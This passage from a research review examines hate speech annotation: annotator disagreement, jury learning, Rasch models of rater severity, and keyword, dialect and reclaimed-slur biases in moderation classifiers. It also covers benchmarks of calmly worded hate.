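*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites a study in which less experienced annotators were more likely than experienced ones to label texts as hate speech. So researchers cannot identify the best-informed annotators by looking for those who apply that label most often.

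### Beliefs, race and the word "racist"

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, provide unusually relevant evidence because they asked people to rate the same posts for offensiveness and for racism. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts. Five contained swearing, five were in African American English, and five were prejudiced against Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants also answered questionnaires about their beliefs. These are the correlations with their ratings of the five prejudiced posts:

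| Annotator's beliefs | Rating for "offensive" | Rating for "racist" |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Even offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

All four predicted ratings of racism better than ratings of offensiveness, which is further evidence that annotators disagree about more than offence. However, some of this is almost built into the questionnaire, because it measured racist beliefs partly by whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal".

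Race had a different effect. Black participants found the prejudiced posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with averages of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. This fits the idea that people can agree about discrimination while differing in how much it affects them. The evidence is weak, though, because only about 80 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference in the racism ratings.

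Ratings of the swearing posts better fit the separation between offence and hateful discrimination. People with traditional values found these posts more offensive, but none of the attitudes Sap and colleagues measured was linked to whether people called them racist.

In Sap and colleagues' second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower ratings for racism. Conservatives gave posts in African American English higher ratings for racism than liberals did, possibly because they associated the dialect with race. On the prejudiced posts, Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who had more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of everyone else, although this difference just missed statistical significance.

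Together, these results support choosing annotators by what they know and believe rather than by race. But a researcher who excludes everyone with a high score for racist beliefs has already decided what counts as racism, and people who disagree with that decision will not trust the labels.

### Predicting how the targeted group will react

Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a group are usually well placed to say whether a statement harms it, because they are the most affected and probably know the most about such harm.

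Their system combines two models. One predicts which group a comment targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular annotator would find the comment, from 0 to 4, using the annotator's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online. The average error in predicting the combined rating of annotators who belonged to the targeted group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the first model had identified exactly the right groups in 58.

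The two reasons for consulting the group support different uses of its answers. People affected by a comment have a claim to have their reactions counted, whereas knowing more is a reason to trust their judgement about whether it discriminates. The system predicts only reactions, because it was trained on ratings of offensiveness. A website could use it to learn that women are likely to find a remark offensive even if most readers don't, but a polite stereotype that few women mind would get a low score even if it discriminates.

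Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if it had one opinion, and say that predicted ratings are no substitute for recruiting its members. Their results give another reason for caution, since the best single predictor of someone's ratings was whether that person thought toxic comments were a problem, narrowly ahead of race.

### Choosing a jury

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let whoever builds a classifier choose whose views it follows. They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 annotators. The model predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film website predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.

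The designer then chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury, usually of twelve people. It might have six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any background. For each new comment, the system randomly draws many juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The designer can also see how often juries of the same make-up would have decided differently, and which small change to the make-up would reverse the verdict.

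In one of the paper's scenarios, the owner of a news-sharing site reserves four jury seats for members of the group an article is about, such as women for an article on women's rights. In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of annotators, and the juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

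None of the jurors has read the comment, and most had rated only about 20 comments before the model began to predict their opinions. The designer also has a lot of power. Someone who wanted to keep sexist jokes on a website could fill the jury with people who enjoy them. Gordon and colleagues defend the method as progress when the person using it has good intentions. It does at least make explicit the choice of whose opinions count, which a majority vote hides.

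Jury learning suits offence better than discrimination. A forum for gay teenagers can reasonably put their comfort first, and another forum can choose differently. But if changing the jurors changed whether a statement counted as homophobic, the designer would be deciding the answer by choosing the jurors. Cercas Curry and colleagues nevertheless cite jury learning approvingly, as an attempt to find the "correct" minority view.

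### Shared experience without agreement

*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) gives reason to doubt that people with the same relevant experience mostly agree, as they should if competence comes from experience. Eight gender studies students labelled abuse in messages that people had sent to three chatbots. Six were women and two were non-binary, and seven of the eight were white. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.63 for sexism but 0.96 for racism.

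Standpoint theory would suggest the opposite, because nearly all the students had more experience of sexism than of racism. But high agreement does not prove competence, since seven white annotators could easily overlook the same things. Racist messages made up less than 1% of the data and may have been easy to spot. The students disagreed about sexism partly because they defined it differently. Some regarded all sexual harassment as sexist because they saw misogyny as its root, while others did not. Only about 22% of the messages labelled as sexual harassment were also labelled as sexist. A sentence in the guidelines could have settled whether sexual harassment always counts as sexism, but more experience of sexism would not obviously have done so.

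The psychologist Joel Martinez found similar disagreement within racial groups. In the first study of *Analytic Racecraft* (2024), he recruited 368 Americans, roughly 100 each from people who identified as Black, Latino and white. They rated anti-immigrant tweets from 1 to 9 for how racist they found them. White participants gave lower ratings on average. But people within each group disagreed with one another as much as people in the whole sample did, Dolan reports in *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (2025). They disagreed partly because some people rated more harshly than others, which researchers can correct for statistically. But they also ranked the tweets differently, so the tweet one person found most racist could be the one another person found least racist.

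Participants from every group tended to agree that aggressive tweets were more racist. But a tweet's tone does not determine whether it discriminates, so this result casts doubt on treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. Black participants may have had no special insight into tweets about immigrants, so the study is better evidence against using broad racial categories than against consulting the people a text targets.

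Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, cite an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, income, politics and similar traits explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators. They instead used what people had written about themselves elsewhere to try to predict their verdicts on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Predictions were most accurate, at 71.4%, when based on five of a person's comments on subjects similar to the dispute, compared with 67.1% for five random comments. But about 70% of verdicts favoured the person asking, so a model that always gave that verdict would have been nearly as accurate. The disputes were about manners and family quarrels, not hate, but the results suggest that predicting a particular person's moral judgements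 is still difficult.

Professional experience does not guarantee agreement. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a study in which two professional moderators judging the same comments reached a kappa of only 0.46.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Annotators sometimes change their own answers, so some disagreement reflects neither a difference of opinion nor a difference in competence. In 2021, *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* reported finding no earlier hate speech project that had checked whether annotators were consistent with themselves.

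The ConvAbuse students labelled a tenth of their messages a second time. Comparing each student's first and second answers gave these scores:

| Question | Agreement with own earlier answer (kappa) | Agreement between students (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it abusive? | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| How severe is it? | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| What does it target? | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Is it direct or implied? | 0.72 | 0.26 |

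About a fifth of the labels were for abuse. At that rate, a kappa of 0.89 means students reversed about 4% of their own answers, and an alpha of 0.69 means two students disagreed on about 10% of messages. So perhaps a third of the disagreement over abuse was ordinary inconsistency. The rest was more stable, which supports the perspectivists' view that disagreement is not just noise. But a stable answer can still be wrong, because someone who misunderstands an instruction will often misunderstand it the same way twice. No separate consistency figures were reported for sexism, where it would have been most useful to know whether the students were hesitating or held different views.

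Martinez had 368 participants rate every tweet three times and excluded 62 of them, about one in six, because their answers were too inconsistent. Most hate speech projects can't check for this because they collect only one answer per person for each comment. They may therefore treat an accidental answer as a real point of view, or give it extra weight because of who gave it. Asking annotators to rate even a small share of the comments again would help researchers avoid both mistakes.

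### When women disagree about sexism

Ella's answer about women leaders is still a problem for giving women's judgements more weight. A vote among the three women goes against her, but that is still majority rule, with fewer voters. Accepting each woman's answer as correct for her would make sexism a matter of individual preference, which Cercas Curry and colleagues want to avoid. They admit that researchers probably cannot find annotators with the right experience for every text, but they do not explain what to do when annotators with that experience disagree.

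One option is to treat people with relevant experience as witnesses whose reasons others can examine. If Ella said no because the remark is too familiar to bother her, her answer belongs under offence. If she said no because she agrees that men are better leaders, that belief is still a stereotype, even though she is a woman. But if she knows that the commenter was quoting a politician to mock him, the label should change, even if the other four annotators missed this. Similarly, one annotator who can explain that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult may be right even if everyone else disagrees, and the others can look for further examples of its use.

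Resolving disagreements through discussion takes more time than counting votes, and confident people may win arguments even when they are wrong. The ConvAbuse researchers discussed difficult examples with their students while writing the guidelines, but deliberately did not force them to agree. That seems sensible, because no amount of discussion would resolve some disagreements. For example, well-informed women can disagree about whether all sexual harassment is sexist, or whether opposing feminism is.

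In those cases somebody has to choose a rule, but researchers can publish how many of the annotators with relevant experience rejected it. They could then train a classifier on one consistent definition of sexism and still keep a record in the dataset of the women who disagreed with it.

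## Separating the comment from the annotator statistically

Some annotators label many comments hateful and others very few, so a comment's majority label depends partly on who rates it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, tried to remove this dependence. Their model uses the same ratings to estimate both how hateful each comment is and how harshly each annotator judges. It belongs to a family of models that Georg Rasch introduced in 1960 for scoring tests and John Linacre extended in the late 1980s to work marked by judges.

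### Ten questions about each comment

The data come from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments posted on YouTube, Twitter and Reddit in 2019. Its 11,143 annotators were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Kennedy and colleagues estimate that less than 1% of online comments are hate speech, so they used a preliminary classifier to select more comments that were likely to be hateful or supportive. They did not filter by slurs, so the corpus could still include politely worded comments.

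Annotators rated each comment's sentiment and then said which groups, if any, it was about. Most of the remaining questions asked how the comment treated those groups. These are the ten components they rated:

| Component | What annotators judged | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | How negative the comment is | −2.62 |
| Respect | How disrespectful it is towards the group | −2.26 |
| Attack or defend | Whether it attacks or defends the group | −1.10 |
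| Insult | Whether it insults the group | −0.94 |
| Status | Whether it calls the group inferior or superior | −0.51 |
| Dehumanise | Whether it dehumanises the group, for example by comparing them to an animal | 0.61 |
| Humiliate | Whether it humiliates the group | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | Whether it meets a written definition of hate speech | 0.86 |
| Violence | Whether it calls for violence against the group | 2.22 |
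| Genocide | Whether it calls for killing a large number of the group | 3.11 |

The model estimates the difficulties from the ratings. A component is difficult if only very hateful comments get high ratings on it, so it makes sense that genocide is at the bottom of the table and negative sentiment at the top. Most questions had five possible answers, on a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Annotators did not use all five consistently, so the researchers later merged some of them.

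Each comment gets a hate score on the same scale as the difficulties. A comment telling a "useless immigrant" to learn the language scored 1.18, and one advising somebody to get a job at a sports shop scored −0.50. A comment defending Muslims against the charge that they are dangerous scored −0.82, so the scale separates at least some counterspeech from the hate it responds to.

### The formula

For each rating, the model compares the probability that the annotator picks a particular answer, $p_k$, with the probability of the answer one step less hateful, $p_{k-1}$:

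$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

- θ (theta) is the hatefulness of the comment, which is its hate score.
- δ (delta) is the difficulty of the component.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the annotator.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of moving up to this answer from the one below, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

All four are in the same unit, the logarithm of the odds. A one-point rise in θ multiplies the odds of the more hateful answer by about 2.7.

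The sign of α is easy to misread, because an annotator with a high α rarely calls anything hateful. The parameter measures severity in the sense of an examiner who rarely gives high marks, and in this model a high mark means a hateful comment. Below, a "strict" annotator is quick to call comments hateful (low α), and a "lenient" one rarely does (high α).

### Three strict annotators or three lenient ones

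Suppose a comment has a hate score of 0.5 and annotators answer a single yes-or-no question about it, with δ and τ both zero. An annotator then says yes with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(\theta - \alpha)})$, and at least two out of three similar annotators say yes with probability $p^2(3 - 2p)$.

| | Strict annotators | Lenient annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (α) | −1.32 | 1.28 |
| θ − α | 1.82 | −0.78 |
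| Chance that one says yes | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Chance that a majority of three says yes | 0.95 | 0.23 |

The comment is the same in both columns, but it is about four times as likely to be labelled hateful in the training data if it goes to the strict annotators. Majority voting widens the gap because it amplifies any tendency the annotators share.

The model estimates the comment's hate score from the annotators' answers. If many strict annotators read the comment, about 86% would say yes, which is 1.82 in log-odds. Adding their α of −1.32 gives a hate score of 0.5. About 31% of lenient annotators would say yes, which is −0.78 in log-odds, and adding their α of 1.28 gives the same score.

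The adjustment also changes what a split vote means. If two out of three annotators say yes, the best estimate of θ is −0.63 when all three are strict and 1.97 when all three are lenient. A majority vote would label both comments hateful, although the second is probably much worse. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.2, because three yes-or-no answers are very little evidence. Ratings on ten components from four people reduce the error considerably.

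### Why the annotators' comments have to overlap

This calculation requires knowing each annotator's α. An annotator who calls 20 out of 26 comments hateful could be strict or could have received an unusually hateful batch, and nobody could tell which if no two annotators read the same comment.

Kennedy and colleagues therefore planned the overlap. They put new comments into groups of four, ranging from mild to extreme, and placed each group in four different batches, so that four people would rate every comment. Each annotator received 20 new comments and six from a small reference set that the researchers had chosen to illustrate different levels of hatefulness. Hundreds of people rated each reference comment.

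If Anna and Ben rate the same comments and Anna consistently gives higher ratings, the difference must come from the annotators. If Ben also rates some of the same comments as Carla, the model can compare Anna with Carla even if those two have rated none in common. The researchers checked that such chains connected all the annotators. No annotator or comment was more than six links from any other, and the average distance was 3.6 links.

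### What a reliability of 0.94 means

Before making the final estimates, the team removed about a third of the annotators and kept 7,619. Some had answered too randomly, finished too quickly or rarely noticed that a comment was about a group. These are sensible reasons, but the team also removed people with extreme severity estimates, who may have held unusual views.

The resulting hate scores had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that roughly 94% of their variation reflects differences between comments and the rest is estimation error. The severity estimates also had a reliability of 0.94, so the model can distinguish strict annotators from lenient ones with some confidence.

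Yet *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports weak agreement between annotators on the components, with Krippendorff's alpha below 0.5 before answers were merged. The two results are compatible because, under the model, strict and lenient annotators should give different answers, and each only needs to be consistent. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that adjusting for annotators' severity replaces agreement as a test of quality.

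That conclusion seems too strong, since a score can be highly reliable while measuring the wrong thing. The reliability figure is also raised by a sample that deliberately includes extreme comments, because comments that are far apart are easier to rank. In addition, the model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as independent, although somebody who misreads the comment will probably get several of them wrong. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a model allowing for this would estimate reliability more accurately.

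### Biases that all annotators share

The model measures an annotator's strictness only relative to other annotators. In the formula, θ and α appear only as a difference, so raising every θ and every α by one point would leave the predicted ratings unchanged. The software therefore has to fix a zero point, and the model can't measure any leniency that all the annotators share.

In *Rating the Raters*, for example, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer the corpus's questions and placed the models on the scale that the human annotators had set. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. If the language models had been the only annotators, their average would have become the zero point and the results would not have shown this tendency.

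A shared tendency of this kind at least doesn't change the order of the comments. It is worse if all the annotators underrate one type of comment, such as polite sexism. If they all rate it one point less hateful than it is, the model's hate scores for those comments will be one point too low, and the error can't be detected from the ratings. This is a realistic concern, because over 80% of the annotators identified as white and all of them were in one country.

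*Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) discusses a comment from the corpus claiming that there are more male comedians because men have to be funny to attract women, whereas "Girls don't need to be funny to have sex." Women rated it as more disrespectful, insulting and humiliating than men did, but both generally agreed that it was not hate speech. Cercas Curry and colleagues would say that it is, because it relies on a stereotype about women. If they are right, adjusting for annotators' severity cannot correct the answer, because strict and lenient annotators alike make the mistake.

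### Annotators who are strict about only some groups

The formula gives each annotator a single α, as if someone quick to see hatred of Black people were equally quick to see hatred of white people. To test this, Sachdeva and colleagues fitted the model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, then compared the two severity estimates for each of 4,276 Black or white annotators who had rated both kinds.

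When a comment was about Black people, the median Black annotator's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high as for an equally hateful comment about white people. For the median white annotator, the odds were almost the same (a ratio of 0.97). Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to see hate in comments about Black people, and women were more inclined than men. Income and education made no significant difference.

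These results are more informative about groups than about individuals. Each annotator rated, on average, fewer than two comments about white people, so the estimates for individual annotators are rough. When the researchers instead added a term to the formula for each combination of annotator and target group, most of these terms did not differ significantly from zero.

A further analysis covered eight racial categories. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators tended to give higher ratings to comments about their own group. There was no significant effect for Latino annotators, although they provided plenty of ratings.

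The extra term shows that an annotator is stricter about one group, but not why. Black annotators may recognise attacks that others miss, or they may recognise the same attacks and feel them more strongly. Sap and colleagues' comparison of offensiveness and racism ratings is tentative evidence for the second explanation, though it included few Black participants.

Sachdeva and colleagues favour the first explanation. They suggest training white annotators to become as sensitive as annotators from minorities, who have experience that white annotators lack. But white annotators were also more sensitive to comments about their own group, and the researchers reject sensitivity that reinforces white supremacy. That is a reasonable moral position, but it does not follow from the model, which treats both kinds of sensitivity the same way.

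Language models' severity also varies by target. Sachdeva and Boudol tested 126 combinations of a language model and a target group, and in 82 the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scores predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful. These differences may not be a fault in the models, because human ratings set the scale. If people underrate hatred of Muslims, a model that rated it correctly would look oversensitive.

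One remedy is to give each annotator several severities. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* fitted a separate Rasch model for each of eight social groups, so every annotator got eight scores. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* gave each user a profile with separate thresholds for nine of the corpus's ten components. Both approaches need more ratings per person than most projects collect.

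Even several severities would not capture every difference between annotators. Sang and Stanton found that annotators' patterns of answers to questions about aspects of hate speech varied with age and personality. Two people could therefore have the same overall α but disagree about what counts as an insult.

The hate score can also hide a split between two groups of annotators. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) measures such splits with an "opposition index", $2 \times \min(P_{low}, P_{high}) \times (1 - P_{mid})$, where the $P$ terms are the shares of annotators who give low, high and middling ratings. The index is 1 if five annotators say a comment is hate speech and five say it isn't, and 0 if all ten say "unclear". Both comments could get a middling hate score, but a moderator would probably want to treat them differently. Zhang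 and Çöltekin tried to predict the index from the text alone, using this corpus and two others, but their models often underestimated it for the most divisive comments.

### How much of the hate score is tone?

Adjusting for annotators' severity removes differences between them, but what remains depends on the questions they answered. None of the ten questions asks annotators how offended they are, but sentiment is largely a matter of tone, and respect and insult are too, to a lesser extent.

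In a Rasch model, two comments rated by the same people get the same hate score if their ratings add up to the same total. Once answers are merged as *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* describes, one annotator can give a comment at most 21 points. Sentiment and respect can contribute at most four points each and insult three, for a total of 11, while status, the component closest to the definition of a discriminatory statement, can contribute only one.

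If an annotator thinks that "Men are better leaders than women" ranks women as inferior, the comment gains a single point for status. The same belief expressed with a string of insults could gain several more points for sentiment, respect and insult. The hate score is therefore a poor way to find politely worded discrimination, because it would rank the polite version well below the crude one, and possibly below a comment that is hostile but not discriminatory.

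In the scale's defence, respect and insult are about the group rather than general manners. If someone writes "Are you fucking stupid?", annotators who see no group in it skip the questions about groups, so those questions add nothing to the comment's score. Contempt for a group is also part of most definitions of hate speech. The corpus keeps every component separate, so researchers can drop the ones they consider too close to tone and estimate the scores again. Kennedy and colleagues say that the choice of components needs more work.

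They also compared the hate score with two scores from Jigsaw, which helped fund the project. The correlation was 0.655 with the toxicity score and 0.423 with the identity attack score.

The first figure, a correlation of 0.655, is weaker evidence that toxicity and hate differ than it first appears, because some of the gap comes from the difficulty of predicting human ratings from text. A straight-line prediction from toxicity accounts for about 43% of the variation in the hate score, but the remaining 57% includes every mistake that Jigsaw's classifier made. Error in the hate score itself explains little of that 57%, since with a reliability of 0.94, a perfect measure of the same thing could still reach a correlation of about 0.97. Kennedy and colleagues' own best classifiers, which they trained on this corpus to predict the hate score, reached only about 0.84.

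The second figure is more surprising. The identity attack score follows the hate score less closely than toxicity does, although it should follow it more closely if the hate score mainly measures attacks on groups. The hate score may depend heavily on tone. Alternatively, because the identity attack score is a probability, it may be close to zero for neutral, friendly and supportive comments alike, while the hate score puts them far apart. This would lower the correlation, which assumes a straight-line relationship. The identity attack classifier may also have been weaker. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

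The annotators' level of agreement on the yes-or-no hate speech question had a correlation of 0.60 with the hate score, slightly lower than the toxicity score's. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish an insult from a call for genocide, or a neutral comment from a supportive one, so it was unlikely to match a continuous scale closely. Still, it is awkward for a measure of hate to correlate about as strongly with a toxicity classifier's score as with annotators' direct answers about hate speech.

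None of these correlations tests whether discrimination and offence are distinct. Distinct things can be closely correlated, which is consistent with Cercas Curry and colleagues' argument, and a weak correlation may only mean that one of two measures of the same thing is bad. A proper test would estimate θ and α separately for discrimination and for offence, then identify which comments score high on one and low on the other. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus cannot be used for this test because its annotators never said how offended they were.

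## The errors of classifiers trained on mixed labels

A classifier learns the features of a text that best predict the text's labels, which may not be the features its designers care about. If annotators tend to call a comment hateful when it contains a slur, a classifier can reproduce most of their labels by detecting slurs. It will then flag harmless comments that contain slurs and miss prejudiced comments that don't.

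### How a classifier comes to rely on swear words

The problem starts with how researchers collect posts to label. Less than 3% of social media posts are offensive, so researchers usually search for likely examples, often with lists of slurs. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) studied the effects in three collections of tweets, using a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. In the 2017 collection by Davidson and colleagues, 99% of tweets contained at least one word from the list. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets contained none, so a model trained on this collection gets almost no examples of hate expressed without these words.

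Annotators then strengthen the link between keywords and labels, especially if they have only brief instructions. This happened with Founta, a collection of about 100,000 tweets named after its first author:

| Annotators' label | Contains a keyword | Contains no keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 2,673 | 2,292 |
| Abusive | 23,755 | 3,395 |
| Neither | 5,517 | 62,364 |

Suppose a developer merges "hateful" and "abusive" into one label for bad tweets. A rule that flags exactly the tweets that contain a keyword would match the merged label 89% of the time. Training adjusts a model until its output fits the labels, so the model will almost certainly learn something close to this rule. The rule catches 82% of the bad tweets overall, but 87% of the abusive ones and only 54% of the hateful ones. The 82% figure hides this gap because abusive tweets outnumber hateful ones by more than five to one.

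BERT, the model Yin and Zubiaga used, had also learned from ordinary text which words are insulting, and training on the tweets then tied those words to the labels. On all three collections, BERT tended to classify hateful or abusive tweets without keywords as harmless. It also flagged some harmless tweets that had keywords, though this error was less common.

False alarms were much rarer with Davidson and colleagues' collection than with the other two. Its coders had instructions not to judge by single words, and nearly all of its harmless tweets contained a keyword, so the model had many examples of innocent swearing. Better instructions and a better choice of texts can therefore prevent some of these errors without asking annotators a second question.

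All three collections have a separate class for offence, but this did not prevent these errors. Each text can belong to only one class, and the model often put hateful tweets containing slurs in the offensive class.

The names of groups, like swear words, can mislead a classifier. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2018 finding that these names can become false signs of toxicity if they appear mostly in abusive training examples. A model may then label a sentence toxic simply because it mentions gay people.

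### African American English

Dialect can become a cue in the same way. African American English is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely the tweet was to be in this dialect. In Davidson and colleagues' collection, that likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" and at −0.06 with "hate speech".

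They then trained classifiers on this collection and on Founta. The table gives the share of tweets that a classifier put in a class when the annotators had not:

| Training data and class | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson, hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Founta, abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta, hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

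The bias is mostly in the labels for offence and abuse. A site that used the first classifier but acted only on its hate speech class would have made few mistakes about African American English. This is an argument for keeping offence and hate speech separate, but not a conclusive one. The Founta classifier wrongly labelled tweets as hateful about twice as often when they were in the dialect. Also, because each tweet can be in only one class, a classifier that labels nearly half of these tweets "offensive" has fewer left to label "hate speech".

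The false alarm rates are also measured against the annotators' labels, so they leave out every harmless tweet that the annotators had called offensive. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' data was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), presumably because the annotators had labelled most of the African American English tweets offensive and the classifier did the same.

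To find out how much came from the annotators, Sap and colleagues asked new workers about 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others were told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% among those shown the dialect and 30.1% among those told to consider race. The share of answers in which workers said they were offended themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% when they were told to consider race. The fall among those shown the dialect was smaller and not significant. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have been trying not to appear prejudiced. But if the answers were sincere, how offended people were depended partly on who they thought was speaking, and a classifier given only the text cannot take this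 into account.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on each of five collections. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found that most of the tools tested were still biased against expressions from the dialect.

Dialect bias is a good reason to distrust classifiers trained on mixed labels, but separating the labels is not the only way to reduce it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used adversarial training, which penalises a model for relying on features that reveal the dialect. They report that this substantially reduced false alarms on African American English and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

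### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves to express pride or affection. A detector that mistakes this for an attack silences people it is supposed to protect. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how well current moderation systems distinguish reclaimed slurs from attacks. It used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and by majority vote about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses.

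The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) and four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), with Perspective as a baseline. Kappa for agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every kappa was negative (worse than chance), and the best was 0.04. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers gave them definitions.

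WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. LlamaGuard 3 flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate, although its policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people. Omni-Moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for hate or harassment, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores near zero.

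Some of the disagreement comes from the study's design, because the community annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt did not tell the language models to do so. A fuller prompt added this instruction and explained that "derogatory" and "offensive" are not synonyms. It improved the results of GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but worsened those of Llama 3 and WildChat. For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence to its policy allowing reclaimed language. Its results improved, but mainly because it became less sensitive. For the n-word, its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.15 on reclaimed posts and by 0.13 on derogatory ones.

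WildGuard is designed to screen requests to chatbots, so its failure here is only weak evidence of how well it works for that purpose. The audit also did not trace any system's errors to its training labels. Separate labels for offence and hateful discrimination might stop a model from treating every slur as an attack, but they would not give it information about who wrote the post.

### Prejudice in calm language

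Detectors also miss prejudice that contains no slurs. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers its users, and found that it relied on slurs to detect hate and easily missed hate without them. Streamers can set AutoMod to allow particular words, but this also lets through messages that use those words as insults.

The most extensive recent test comes from Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*. They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing collections and produced versions that argue for the same hostile view in reasonable-sounding language. A typical example appeals to public safety, states that some group increases crime, and leaves readers to conclude that the group should go. Two further versions are harder to detect. One replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the other disguises the hostility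 with disclaimers and hints. The table gives the percentage of posts that each system identified as hate:

| System | Original post | Calm argument | Coded group name | Disguised hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (1B) | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

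HateRoBERTa, a conventional classifier trained on labelled hate speech, lost most of its ability to detect hate once the wording became calm. General language models did better, though GPT-5 mini still missed about 30% of the calm arguments.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. The researchers kept only versions that passed an automatic safety check, so they selected for texts that software tends to miss. Human checkers could infer the hostile view in 85% of the calm arguments but in only 64% of the disguised posts, so not every miss was a mistake. Even so, a detector that matched the checkers would have caught about three times as many disguised posts as the average system did. A bigger flaw is that the main test contained no harmless posts, so a system that labelled everything hateful would have scored 100%.

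Su and colleagues also tried stating the unspoken step in the argument, for example that the group harms the community. This raised the share of disguised posts identified by one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 23% to 92%. They conclude that the models can recognise hate but fail to reconstruct the reasoning. That seems right, although the added sentence is openly hostile, which made the second task much easier. Their conclusion also means that mixed labels are only part of the explanation, because a model trained on perfectly separated labels would still have to work out what a writer is implying.

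The systems did worst on hostility about politics and social class, followed by gender and sexuality, where prejudice often resembles ordinary political argument. Many definitions of hate speech exclude politics and class, so some of those misses would be correct under another definition. The test also focuses on arguments for excluding or blaming a group, so it provides less evidence about one-line stereotypes such as "Men are better leaders than women". The best evidence on these is still that toxicity scores perform poorly on polite sexism.

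### Nine classifiers and three million comments

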